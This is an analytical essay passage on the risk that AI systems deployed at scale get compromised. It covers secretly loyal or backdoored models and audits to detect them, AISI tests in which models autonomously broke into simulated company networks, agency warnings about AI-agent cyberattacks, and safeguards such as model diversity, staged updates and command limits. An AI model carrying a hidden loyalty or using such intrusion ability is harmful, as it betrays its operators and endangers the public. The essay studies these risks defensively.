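A buyer normally has good reason to test a product honestly. Writing for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that this is not true when a defect would benefit the buyer. US security agencies have a strong motive to check a model for loyalty to China or to the company that built it, but a president's appointees have no comparable motive to check it for loyalty to the president. Every American institution that can now evaluate the most advanced models for government is part of the executive branch.

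The executive also has great power over the companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department decides on export licences for AI chips, and other agencies enforce competition law. A company that wanted its model approved quickly could guess what the officials approving it would like, and make the model favour the president without being ordered to.

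FAI therefore proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps inside the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. It would have a legal right to test government models and would publish its results where possible. Companies might welcome it, because they could tell an official who asked for a hidden loyalty that the auditors would find it. Evidence from Lamerton and Roger suggests that the auditors would find it only if they had much more access than a chat window provides.

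An evaluator under Congress would also have blind spots. If the president's party controlled Congress, its leaders might not press the evaluator very hard, and they might not look for models secretly loyal to themselves. The executive's testers should therefore keep testing too, because they have a motive to catch a disloyal company head, whom Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the most likely source of a secret loyalty. The two sets of testers would be most useful if neither could stop the other from examining a model or reporting what it found.

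Until Congress acts, Dillingham and colleagues want independent researchers to audit commercial models, which many government offices use in the same form as the public. Such audits would work quite well for a congressional aide's chatbot but less well for the armed forces, which run models on classified networks and have reportedly had at least one trained further on military data. An outsider who tested only the commercial version could not find a loyalty added during that later training.

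## What evidence each side needs

A buyer with full access to a machine still has to decide how much testing is enough. For ordinary reliability, the buyer can work this out fairly well with statistics, and a large operator can collect the data in a few years. The same statistics are of very little use for estimating the risk of compromise, which requires other kinds of evidence.

### How much a clean record proves

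Suppose a machine does a task *n* times without failing. If its true failure rate is *r*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *r*)^*n*. We can reasonably rule out any rate that would make this chance less than 5%, so the highest remaining rate solves (1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05. For large *n*, that rate is very close to 3 / *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the machine fails no more than about once in 1,000 trials.

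The trials must be independent and resemble the work the AI will do later. Running the same easy case three thousand times provides little more evidence than running it once.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Waymo has since driven almost 275 million miles without a human driver, but its cars have been in fatal crashes, so the calculation for a fleet with no deaths doesn't apply to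 it. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes far fewer miles.

Some systems have to be so reliable that no practical amount of testing could show it. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using the example of aircraft software that may fail only once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and the rule of three requires three times that much testing without a failure. They also showed that if a program has run for a thousand hours without failing, an engineer who started with no strong view of its failure rate should give it only about an even chance of getting through the next thousand.

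Engineers offer other evidence, such as the record of similar programs, the quality of the development process, or a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini argued that none of it closes a gap this large. For instance, a proof shows that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong.

AI's promoters seldom need to show a failure rate as low as once in a billion hours, because the people they want to replace fail much more often than that. To show that a machine causes at most ten serious harms per million decisions, they need about 300,000 decisions without a serious harm. A large service makes that many in a few months.

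### What a comparison with people must hold equal

A long record is no use if the machine and the people were doing different jobs. At least six things have to match:

- The cases. Suppose half of all human errors occur in the hardest 5% of cases, and the machine passes those cases to people. The machine will then look almost twice as good as people even if it is no better.
- The conditions, including the place, the time of day and the workload.
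- The definition of a failure, and the chance that anyone records it. A machine may log every small bump, while a driver keeps quiet about most of them.
- The help available. A car with remote workers behind it should compete with a driver who has modern warning systems, and an AI judge with a judge who has good guidelines.
- The version. Results from a program that the supplier has since replaced count only so far as the new one behaves like the old.
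- Deliberate harm. An analyst who counts hijacked machines must also count bribed officials.

Random assignment takes care of the first two. An insurer could randomly assign each claim to a person or a program and compare the results a year later. A police force can't reasonably choose at random who attends a siege, so the evidence there will probably stay worse.

### Why fifty million miles are only one test

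A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year covers 50 million miles in that time. Every mile tests the cars' driving. But if all the cars run the same software from the same supplier, the whole year is only one test of whether somebody takes over that software. Adding another thousand cars would double the evidence about driving without adding any about takeovers.

The right unit for takeovers is therefore the fleet-year. After five years without one, the highest yearly chance we can't rule out solves (1 − *p*)^5 = 0.05, which gives about 45%. (The shortcut 3 / *n* gives 60%, because it works badly for small numbers.)

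| Fleet-years without a takeover | Highest yearly chance not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These are upper limits, not estimates. Hardly anyone would guess that a competent company has a 45% chance of losing its fleet each year, but our reasons for doubting it don't come from the clean record. Pooling companies' records helps a little. Ten fleets with five clean years each give fifty fleet-years, which lowers the upper limit to 5.8%, provided the ten are about equally well defended and don't share a supplier.

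The table also assumes that the chance stays the same every year and that each year is a real test. A dormant backdoor violates the second assumption. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a fleet's software contains a backdoor whose owner would use it only in a war, and a 2% chance of such a war each year. Five years without an attack should lower the estimated chance of a backdoor only from 5% to about 4.5%, because those years would probably have passed without an attack even if the backdoor existed.

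The first assumption fails if attackers improve. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 1% in the first year and doubles every year. The fleet then has a 72% chance of getting through five years without a takeover, but its chance of being taken over in the sixth year is 32%. An operator reassured by five good years would be facing the highest risk so far.

### Better evidence than a frightening story

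Critics should also have some evidence for each step of the attacks they describe. It is easy to describe how hackers might turn taxis into weapons, and each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen. If a plot needs five steps and each has an even chance of working, the whole plot works about 3% of the time.

One source of evidence is an attack exercise, in which an organisation has a hired team or an AI model try to break into its system. The organisation records what access the attackers started with, how long they took, what they spent, who was defending, and how many attempts failed. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a successful break-in would take an unskilled attacker a week or an expert team a year. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI for the British government, ran a similar exercise on itself. Over two weeks,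 it used a range of leading models to search a staging copy of its research platform for configuration mistakes, and found and fixed several real ones.

A team's failure to break a system gives a rough minimum price for an attack. If the team spent three months and $200,000, people of similar skill would probably have to spend at least that much to succeed, but a government with a hundred times the budget might still break it.

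Near misses are more common than disasters, so an analyst has more of them to count. Suppose the suppliers in an industry have had forty known break-ins to their office networks, and in two of these the intruders reached the system that issues updates. A supplier that has one break-in every two years then has a roughly 2.5% chance each year of an intruder reaching that system. A takeover needs at least one further step, so the chance of a takeover by this route should be lower. This estimate is shaky but far more useful than "less than 45%". Its main weakness is that it can't include break-ins that went unnoticed. In June 2017, for example, specialists examined a near miss at Petro Rabigh and took it for a mechanical fault.

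Other tests measure the size of the loss, *L*, instead of its probability. An operator can send a harmless marked file through its update channel and count how many machines accept it before somebody stops it. Real attacks also provide such counts. According to JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of an FBI notice, attackers who compromised a cloud backup service run by the software company ConnectWise then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The notice doesn't give the number of attempts that worked.

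A recovery drill measures how long the harm would last. In the earlier example of a city's electricity, an AI system broke even at a 0.21% yearly chance of compromise if a compromise cut power for ten days, and at 2.1% if it cut power for one. A drill in which engineers wipe the system and restore power in a day therefore helps the promoter's case as much as a tenfold cut in the chance of compromise. The drill has to be real, because a written recovery plan may depend on a password stored on the computers that have just failed.

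### What a clean audit does to a probability

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5% chance that a program contains a backdoor, and hires auditors who find 70% of backdoors and never flag a clean program. They find nothing. Out of 1,000 such programs, 50 would have a backdoor, and the auditors would find 35 of those and miss 15. The 950 clean programs would all pass. So 15 of the 965 programs that pass would have a backdoor, and the chance that this program has one drops from 5% to about 1.6%.

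If the backdoor's owner has a 10% chance of using it in any given year, the yearly chance of compromise from this source falls from 0.5% to about 0.16% after the audit. For the city facing ten days without power, that brings the risk below the 0.21% threshold and makes the AI system worth using. The audit would be worth a good deal of money there, though it wouldn't protect against an intruder who breaks in later.

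The result depends on auditors finding 70% of backdoors. Scripted conversations would have left the chance of compromise at 5%, because they failed to reveal secret loyalties unless auditors already knew whom the model served. An auditor's reputation is poor evidence of its detection rate, but a buyer can measure that rate by having someone else plant backdoors in test copies of the model and counting how many the auditors find.

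If the auditors find 14 of the 20 planted backdoors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%, and the chance of a backdoor after a clean audit from 2.8% to 0.6%. Even if they find all 20, they might miss up to 14% of backdoors, by the same logic as the rule of three, and the chance of a backdoor after a clean audit could be as high as 0.7%. The planted backdoors may also be easier to find than those of an attacker who has studied the auditors' methods. Repeating the audit with the same methods adds little evidence, since whatever hid a backdoor the first time will probably hide it again.

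The starting figure of 5% is a judgement, and reasonable people will differ. After a passed audit, someone who began at 30% should come down to about 11%, and someone who began at 0.1% should come down to 0.03%, so each estimate falls to roughly a third of what it was. They can calculate this only if the auditor discloses the detection rate along with the pass.

### What an attack costs in late 2026

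AISI has made the most careful recent measurement of what attackers can do. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. AISI estimated that the 32-step attack would take people 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts. AISI had left a weak route into the network for models to find.

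AISI's next test was much harder. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no planted attack route. Two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the effort and cost.

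| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which is still very high. The security company Irregular found a similar jump on a different set of problems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, produced with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

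The conditions of the British test affect how much its result shows. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. The network had automatic security controls, but nobody was monitoring it and responding to attacks. It was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, and the models had no internet access. A setup error also gave them more initial access than AISI had intended, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. AISI didn't have human hackers attack the same network, so the result doesn't show how much cheaper the models are than people.

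Some of these conditions do more than others to make the result less alarming. A criminal can't simply switch off OpenAI's safeguards, but can download an open model and remove its restrictions. AISI found in 2026 that the best downloadable models trailed the leading ones in its cyber tests by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured the year before, though it warned that they might not match the most recent jumps. The lack of defenders is a more serious limit. In July, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) noted in *When AI Agents Attack* that Mythos Preview had struggled in AISI's earlier tests against a network that was both hardened and actively defended. Models can now beat a hardened network, but the December test didn't measure how they would do against an active defence.

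Hijacking a robotaxi fleet would cost more than $168, because the attacker would have to understand the vehicles, stay hidden and find a way to get paid. But a cheaper attack makes smaller targets worthwhile. In the earlier example, an attack on a fleet cost $10 million, had a 10% chance of success and earned $50,000 per machine, so it was profitable only against fleets of more than 2,000 machines. If AI cut the cost to $1 million, the attack would be profitable against fleets of more than 200.

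### The warnings of November and December

Until recently, there was little sign of this outside tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, several governments reported cases.

*Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, a 24 November notice from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed the country's first attacks carried out with the help of AI agents. All the attacks then known to the agency had succeeded, and the victims included operators of critical infrastructure. The agents searched for weaknesses, chose tools and planned their next steps, often in a fraction of the time a person would need. The number of such agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October.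 Three days later, EconoTimes' *Switzerland Confirms Five AI-Agent Attacks, Four Successful Breaches* (2026) gave the agency chief's updated count of five attacks, three of them on infrastructure operators. Two of those three succeeded, and none of the five caused significant disruption.

This is a good example of near misses and of their limits. Organisations are much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt, so four breaches in five attacks doesn't mean that AI agents succeed 80% of the time. The methods were also ordinary. The Swiss notice mentions easily guessed passwords and known software flaws, and the agency's chief said that agents can't get into a system without a flaw (Constantin, 2026, *Swiss cyber chief*). That is true, but AI agents are getting better at finding unknown flaws. Both successful models in the British test did original security research.

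On 24 November, Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme* (2026) reported that the incident team at Italy's national cybersecurity agency had described how AI agents could compromise many systems within hours. A day later, Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026) reported traces of AI agents in attacks on Italian targets. The cybersecurity agency's director, Andrea Quacivi, told chief executives to deal at once with the weaknesses in outdated technology, which could now prove fatal.

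The FBI's November notice, which JC Post reprinted, gives more technical detail. It describes ARTEX, a free program that uses a language model to carry out most stages of a break-in. Attackers had used it since at least August, and some went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. The FBI says people with minimal technical skill can use it to run complex attacks on several targets at once. ARTEX's developer took the original down in October, but copies still circulate.

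On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described ARTEX as an example of a wider shift to largely automated attacks ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). It says attackers have used such tools since at least October against several kinds of critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement. It also warns that periodic penetration tests, the usual form of attack exercise, measure only how well an organisation withstands attacks at human speed. A pass in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that an operator could withstand the automated attacks of 2026.

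None of these agencies has published the figures needed to turn the warnings into a yearly probability. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) points out that the FBI's December notice doesn't identify the attackers or the American agencies they targeted. Nobody has a full count of the attacks that failed, and none of the notices describes a takeover of a fleet of machines. The notices are decent evidence that *p* is rising for organisations with ordinary weaknesses, but weak evidence of how high it is for any particular operator.

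### How often people betray their employers

Analysts should count insider attacks by the people the machines would replace as carefully as they count attacks on the machines. The data are patchy because insiders who are never caught don't appear in them.

Police are among the better-studied groups. *Police Integrity Lost* (Stinson et al., 2016) used news reports to find 6,724 cases in which American officers were arrested between 2005 and 2011, involving 5,545 officers. That is about 800 officers a year out of more than 700,000, or roughly one in 900. Arrests are an awkward measure of corruption. Many were for offenses like drunk driving and domestic violence, which don't show that an officer was acting for someone else. Arrest figures also omit officers who haven't been caught, which would have included the thieves in Baltimore's Gun Trace Task Force for most of their careers.

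The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 *Report to the Nations* covers 1,921 cases of employees stealing from or defrauding their employers. The typical scheme cost $145,000 and lasted 12 months before anyone discovered it. Tips exposed 43% of the schemes, and more than half of those tips came from other employees. Copies of a program don't report one another, so an organisation that replaces its staff with them removes dishonest employees but also loses one of its best ways of detecting fraud.

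A 2013 study by Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure examined more than 120 insider cases and found that 76% of the insiders had acted on their own initiative. Outsiders had recruited or exploited another 15% after those insiders joined their organisations, and only 6% had joined in order to do harm. Most human insiders are therefore pursuing their own ends, often petty ones, whereas a person who takes over a thousand machines has one purpose for all of them.

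These figures change the break-even probability. The earlier example of a thousand officials assumed that each had a 1% chance of being corrupt in a given year, which gave a break-even probability of 2%. At 0.1%, close to the arrest rate for American police, it would be 1.1%. At 5%, which might be realistic for a badly run department, it would be 6%. Without some idea of how corrupt the present staff are, a buyer can't say what chance of compromise is acceptable in the machine.

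### Who should have to prove their case

Evidence about the risk of compromise is so thin that many decisions will depend on which side has to supply it. If promoters must prove that a takeover is very unlikely, they will usually fail, and people will keep the job. Critics will usually fail too if they must prove that a takeover is likely.

The argument against making promoters wait is that people die in the meantime. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves modelled what would happen if self-driving cars went on sale once they were 10% safer than human drivers, instead of 75% or 90% safer. Over several decades the earlier start saved more lives, in some scenarios hundreds of thousands more. The deaths caused by waiting are also much more certain than deaths from a hijacking. It is also somewhat unfair to demand proof only from the newcomer, since no police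 force has ever had to show that its officers couldn't be bribed.

The case for an early start is strongest when the remaining harm consists of many separate crashes, which engineers can study and reduce as they go. A takeover may not give them that chance to learn gradually. The supplier also holds most of the evidence, such as the source code, access logs and results of attack exercises, so if critics had to prove their case, the supplier could win by publishing nothing.

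In dangerous industries, the burden of proof has mostly fallen on the operator. A large British chemical works must show the regulator that it has taken all the measures necessary to prevent a major accident. It usually does this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI. It argues that nobody can justify deploying an advanced system, or deciding not to, without understanding it well enough, so anyone who refuses to deploy it bears some of the burden too.

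Barrett and colleagues tried out their method on an imaginary robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The company would need to base its own safety case on one for the AI model, and the researchers note that developers don't currently provide these to customers. They also warn that AI can now write a document that reads like a coherent safety case even though no human understands the system it describes. A regulator who accepts such a document as proof may leave nobody responsible for showing that the system is safe.

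It would be sensible to require suppliers to produce the evidence they hold, and critics to name a route to compromise that this evidence doesn't rule out. How sure the buyer must then be before accepting a machine depends on which mistake would do more harm. Suppose the earlier machine, which avoids 90 harms a year, has a yearly chance of compromise of either 0.01% or 5%, and nobody knows which. If a compromise would cause 9,000 harms, wrongly rejecting the machine leads to an average of about 89 extra harms a year, and wrongly accepting it leads to 360. The buyer should accept it only if at least 80% sure that the chance is 0.01%. If a compromise would cause 90,000 harms, the buyer should be at least 98% sure.

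A good audit and a well-documented attack exercise might justify 80% confidence. It is hard to see what would justify 98% while attackers are improving this quickly, so a promoter who needs 98% would do better to reduce the damage one compromise can cause.

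## Ways to limit how much one compromise can reach

An operator can sometimes limit the damage from a compromise and keep most of the routine gain. The machine that avoids 90 harms a year would cause 9,000 if someone took it over. Suppose a restriction lowers the harms it avoids to 81 a year but cuts the harms from a takeover to 900. The break-even probability of a takeover then rises from 1% to 9% a year. But the restriction allows nine more harms every year, and it prevents 8,100 only in a year with a takeover, so it is worth having only if the yearly chance of a takeover is above about 0.11% (9 / 8,100).

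### Programs written separately still share mistakes

One precaution is to avoid depending on a single program. In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 tries and their failures are independent, two or more fail on the same try about three times in a million.

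Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such failures are independent. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have coincided on only about 127 cases.

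Students at one university made the same mistakes as students at the other. For example, four of the 27 students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they work separately.

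Voting still helped a great deal. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that single programs failed about 700 times in a million on average, and groups of three about 40 times. If the failures had been independent, groups of three would have failed about once in a million, given the failure rates of the 27 programs. A later NASA study also found that failures were not independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

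AI has made it cheap to produce separate versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. Many contained the same geometry error, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, about a threefold reduction, compared with about seventeenfold for the students' programs.

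Using different models helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Groups of three versions achieved 43% of the improvement expected from independent failures, but less than 30% when one model wrote all three.

### Models from different companies make similar errors

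The same problem arises when models make decisions themselves instead of writing programs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| Set of questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
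|---|---|---|
| 71 models, four choices per question | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models, usually ten choices | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company were more alike, but so were accurate models from different companies. Picking the two best models on the market may therefore give a buyer less diversity than picking two mediocre ones.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If twenty employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75^20). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

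*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. By the formula used earlier for panels of AI judges, three models whose errors correlate at 0.78 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such results depend on how one defines independence. If two models both fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones, they will agree more often than a simple formula predicts, even if they are unrelated. This is a good objection to blaming shared training data, but it does little to reassure an operator because, as Knight and Leveson wrote of their programs, it makes no practical difference why two versions fail on the same input.

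### What several suppliers do against an attacker

None of these experiments included an attacker. Two models that make the same mistakes may still come from companies with separate passwords, engineers and update channels. Bribing an engineer at one company would then give no access to the other. So using several suppliers may protect better against a stolen password than against shared errors. It should protect less well against planted false information, which can fool both models at once.

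Suppose a city splits 1,000 police robots equally between two suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of compromise a year. The city is now about twice as likely to lose robots, but it will almost certainly lose only 500 at a time. The average loss is still ten robots a year, so the simple break-even probability doesn't change. The split helps if the other 500 robots can contain the hijacked ones, or if the city can manage with half its fleet. If damage grows with the square of the number lost, the split roughly halves the average damage.

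The city could instead have every robot run models from three suppliers and act only when at least two agree. An attacker would then need to compromise two suppliers. The chance of that is about 0.03% a year if the compromises are independent. But if all three models run on the same cloud service, and an attacker has a 0.5% chance a year of taking over that service, the total chance rises to about 0.53%, nearly eighteen times as high.

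Thapa and colleagues list other things suppliers may share, including training data, software libraries, hardware and update channels. Poisoned text in a public dataset can reach every model trained on it. If the city sends all three models to its robots from one server, whoever controls that server can replace all three or change the code that counts their votes. A buyer therefore needs to know who each supplier is and what it depends on.

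A second supplier can also make the service less reliable. A robotaxi fleet that drives a billion miles a year avoids about 200 serious crashes. If half those miles went to a supplier whose cars avoided only half as many crashes per mile, there would be 50 more serious crashes a year. Forethought still recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, partly because similarly capable systems could monitor each other. This monitoring would stop working if one company's systems became much more capable than the rest.

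Two programs can also check each other without voting. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system around Gothenburg, Sweden, that ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. If each program is independently wrong once in 1,000 decisions, the trains stop unnecessarily about twice in 1,000 decisions, and both programs are wrong at once in one decision in a million. An attacker who controlled one program could stop every train, but would have to control both to cause a collision.

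### Limits that the AI system can't change

A good limit still holds when an attacker controls everything the AI system controls. A fence keeps a delivery robot on a factory site even if somebody rewrites its software. A boundary on a digital map may not, because the same software reads the map. The fence also stops the robot from making useful deliveries off the site.

Physical interlocks work in a similar way. A separate device could keep a robotaxi below 25 miles per hour. A car at that speed has a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 50, so the worst crashes would be less severe. But journeys would be slower, the cars could not use fast roads, and a car at 25 can still kill a pedestrian. The device would not help if the supplier could reprogram it through the channel that updates the car.

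Spending caps need to apply to all of a company's AI agents combined, as well as to each one. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI purchasing agents that may each spend $1,000 a day. Someone who takes over one agent can steal at most $1,000 a day, but someone who takes over the program they share can steal $1 million a day. If the agents normally spend a total of $100,000 a day, the company's bank could enforce a combined daily limit of $200,000, which would cut the possible loss by 80%. The limit would sometimes block legitimate purchases on busy days. An attacker could also stay below the limit and steal a little every day, so the company would still have to check its accounts.

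Forethought proposes a similar limit for military AI, under which no single person could direct enough systems to stage a coup. It's hard to say what share would be safe, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to stage one. If no commander may direct more than 5% of an army's robots, a commander who needs 20% to seize power has to recruit at least three others, any of whom could refuse. The limit would also slow coordination in a war.

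This limit fails if it applies only to commanders. Twenty officers might each command 5% of the robots while one company can update every robot, or one head of state can give orders to all twenty officers. The army should apply the same limit to anyone who holds an update key, an administrator's password or the power to override local commanders. For the most dangerous actions, it could require approval from two people who don't answer to each other.

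### Updating a few machines at a time

A supplier can release an update to a small group of machines, wait, and continue only if nothing goes wrong, as CrowdStrike now does with its detection rules.

Suppose an operator with 10,000 machines installs each update on 100 of them for a day, then on 1,000 for another day, then on the rest, and stops the rollout as soon as any machine shows a fault. The number of machines a bad update reaches depends on how quickly the fault appears.

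| How often the fault appears | Stops at 100 machines | Stops at 1,000 | Reaches all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 1% of updated machines a day | 63% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| On 0.01% of updated machines a day | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| On no machine until a set date next month | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Releasing an update in stages catches common faults very well but often misses rare ones. It doesn't stop an attack with a delayed trigger, because the update behaves normally until every machine has it. Waiting longer helps with rare faults, but an attacker can always choose a later date or a signal that no tester will send.

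An attacker who controls the update channel may be able to bypass a staged rollout by sending a clean file to the first 100 machines and a malicious one to the others, or by skipping the early stages entirely. To prevent this, the owner can take a digital fingerprint of the file that passed the trial and have each machine reject any file with a different fingerprint. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Forethought recommends fingerprinting AI models after training for a similar reason. A fingerprint can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the file when the fingerprint was taken.

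Keeping some machines on an older version partly defends against delayed triggers. If a tenth of the fleet stays three months behind, a backdoor from last month's update can't affect those machines, although one from last year's can. But the older machines lack recent security fixes. Even the two-day schedule in the table leaves 9,900 machines without a new fix on the first day and 9,000 on the second. That is a serious drawback when some attacks, as the FBI has warned, take only hours. Operators might reasonably release urgent security fixes faster than new features, though an attacker would then want to disguise a malicious update as an urgent fix.

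### What a person adds to a machine

A human check can catch errors that a machine misses, provided the two tend to miss different things. Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that an AI system can be useful as a second check even if its own score looks too low to be safe. In Radpour's hypothetical example, a researcher spots 80% of the hazards in a laboratory and an AI assistant spots 70%. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3).

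If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the person and the AI system both miss the same hazard about 15% of the time. If the AI system misses everything that the person misses, that figure rises to 20%, and the AI system adds nothing. Radpour thinks the errors will usually differ, because software doesn't get tired or stop noticing familiar dangers, but warns that people may accept wrong answers without checking.

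A researcher who defers to an AI assistant can miss more hazards than one working alone, because when the assistant reports no hazard, the researcher sometimes believes it and doesn't look. The difference is even larger if an attacker has taken over the assistant and made it hide hazards.

| How often the person checks after an all-clear | Hazards missed, sound AI system | Hazards missed, compromised AI system |
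|---|---|---|
| Always | 6% | 20% |
| Half the time | 18% | 60% |
| Never | 30% | 100% |

A researcher working alone misses 20%. Working with a sound system, the researcher misses less than that if they check it at least about 42% of the time. If the system is compromised, the pair can at best match the researcher working alone, and only if the researcher checks every time. The checks also have to use information from outside the system, because an operator learns nothing by checking a hijacked control system against the readings on its own screen.

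### Whether people keep their skills

Colonoscopy provides some of the best evidence on how using AI affects experts. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of 19 Polish doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics introduced an AI system that points out possible growths, and the doctors used it in some examinations but not others. In the three months before the system was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or cancer in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, that rate was 22.4% in the examinations they did without AI.

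That is a large fall for such experienced doctors, but the study didn't assign doctors or periods at random. The patients seen before and after differed somewhat, and the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill through AI and called the Polish result an early signal.

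A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors found more with AI, but showed no clear change afterwards once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

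The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish conditions seem closer to an emergency, because staff would have been relying on AI until it failed. Even if their skills returned after several weeks of practice, that would be too late to help much at the start of the emergency.

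Both groups of doctors also kept doing examinations themselves, and full automation would give people far less practice. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their firm removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. New staff may never learn the skill. The article also describes a trial by Anthropic in which 26 software engineers who could use an AI assistant for a coding task later averaged 50% in a quiz on the task, while 26 who couldn't averaged 67%.

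### Whether staff could take over a whole fleet

Even people who have kept their driving skills can't replace an automated fleet if there are too few of them. A thousand taxis running day and night need about 4,200 drivers, each working forty hours a week. A company that has replaced its drivers won't keep that many people on standby for an emergency that may never happen.

It could keep 420 drivers and have them drive a tenth of the cars every day, which would also keep them in practice. By Waymo's figures, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis avoids about ten serious crashes a year, so leaving a tenth of the driving to people would result in about one more a year. In an emergency, the drivers could maintain a tenth of the service, perhaps for hospital patients and others who most need it. The cars would need steering wheels, and brakes that work without the compromised software.

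A bank or government office could similarly have people decide a small, random share of its ordinary cases. This would preserve their skills, and differences between the human and machine decisions might reveal a fault. It wouldn't provide enough people to handle every case in a crisis, so the organisation would also have to choose in advance which work could wait.

### Stopping one machine and stopping a thousand

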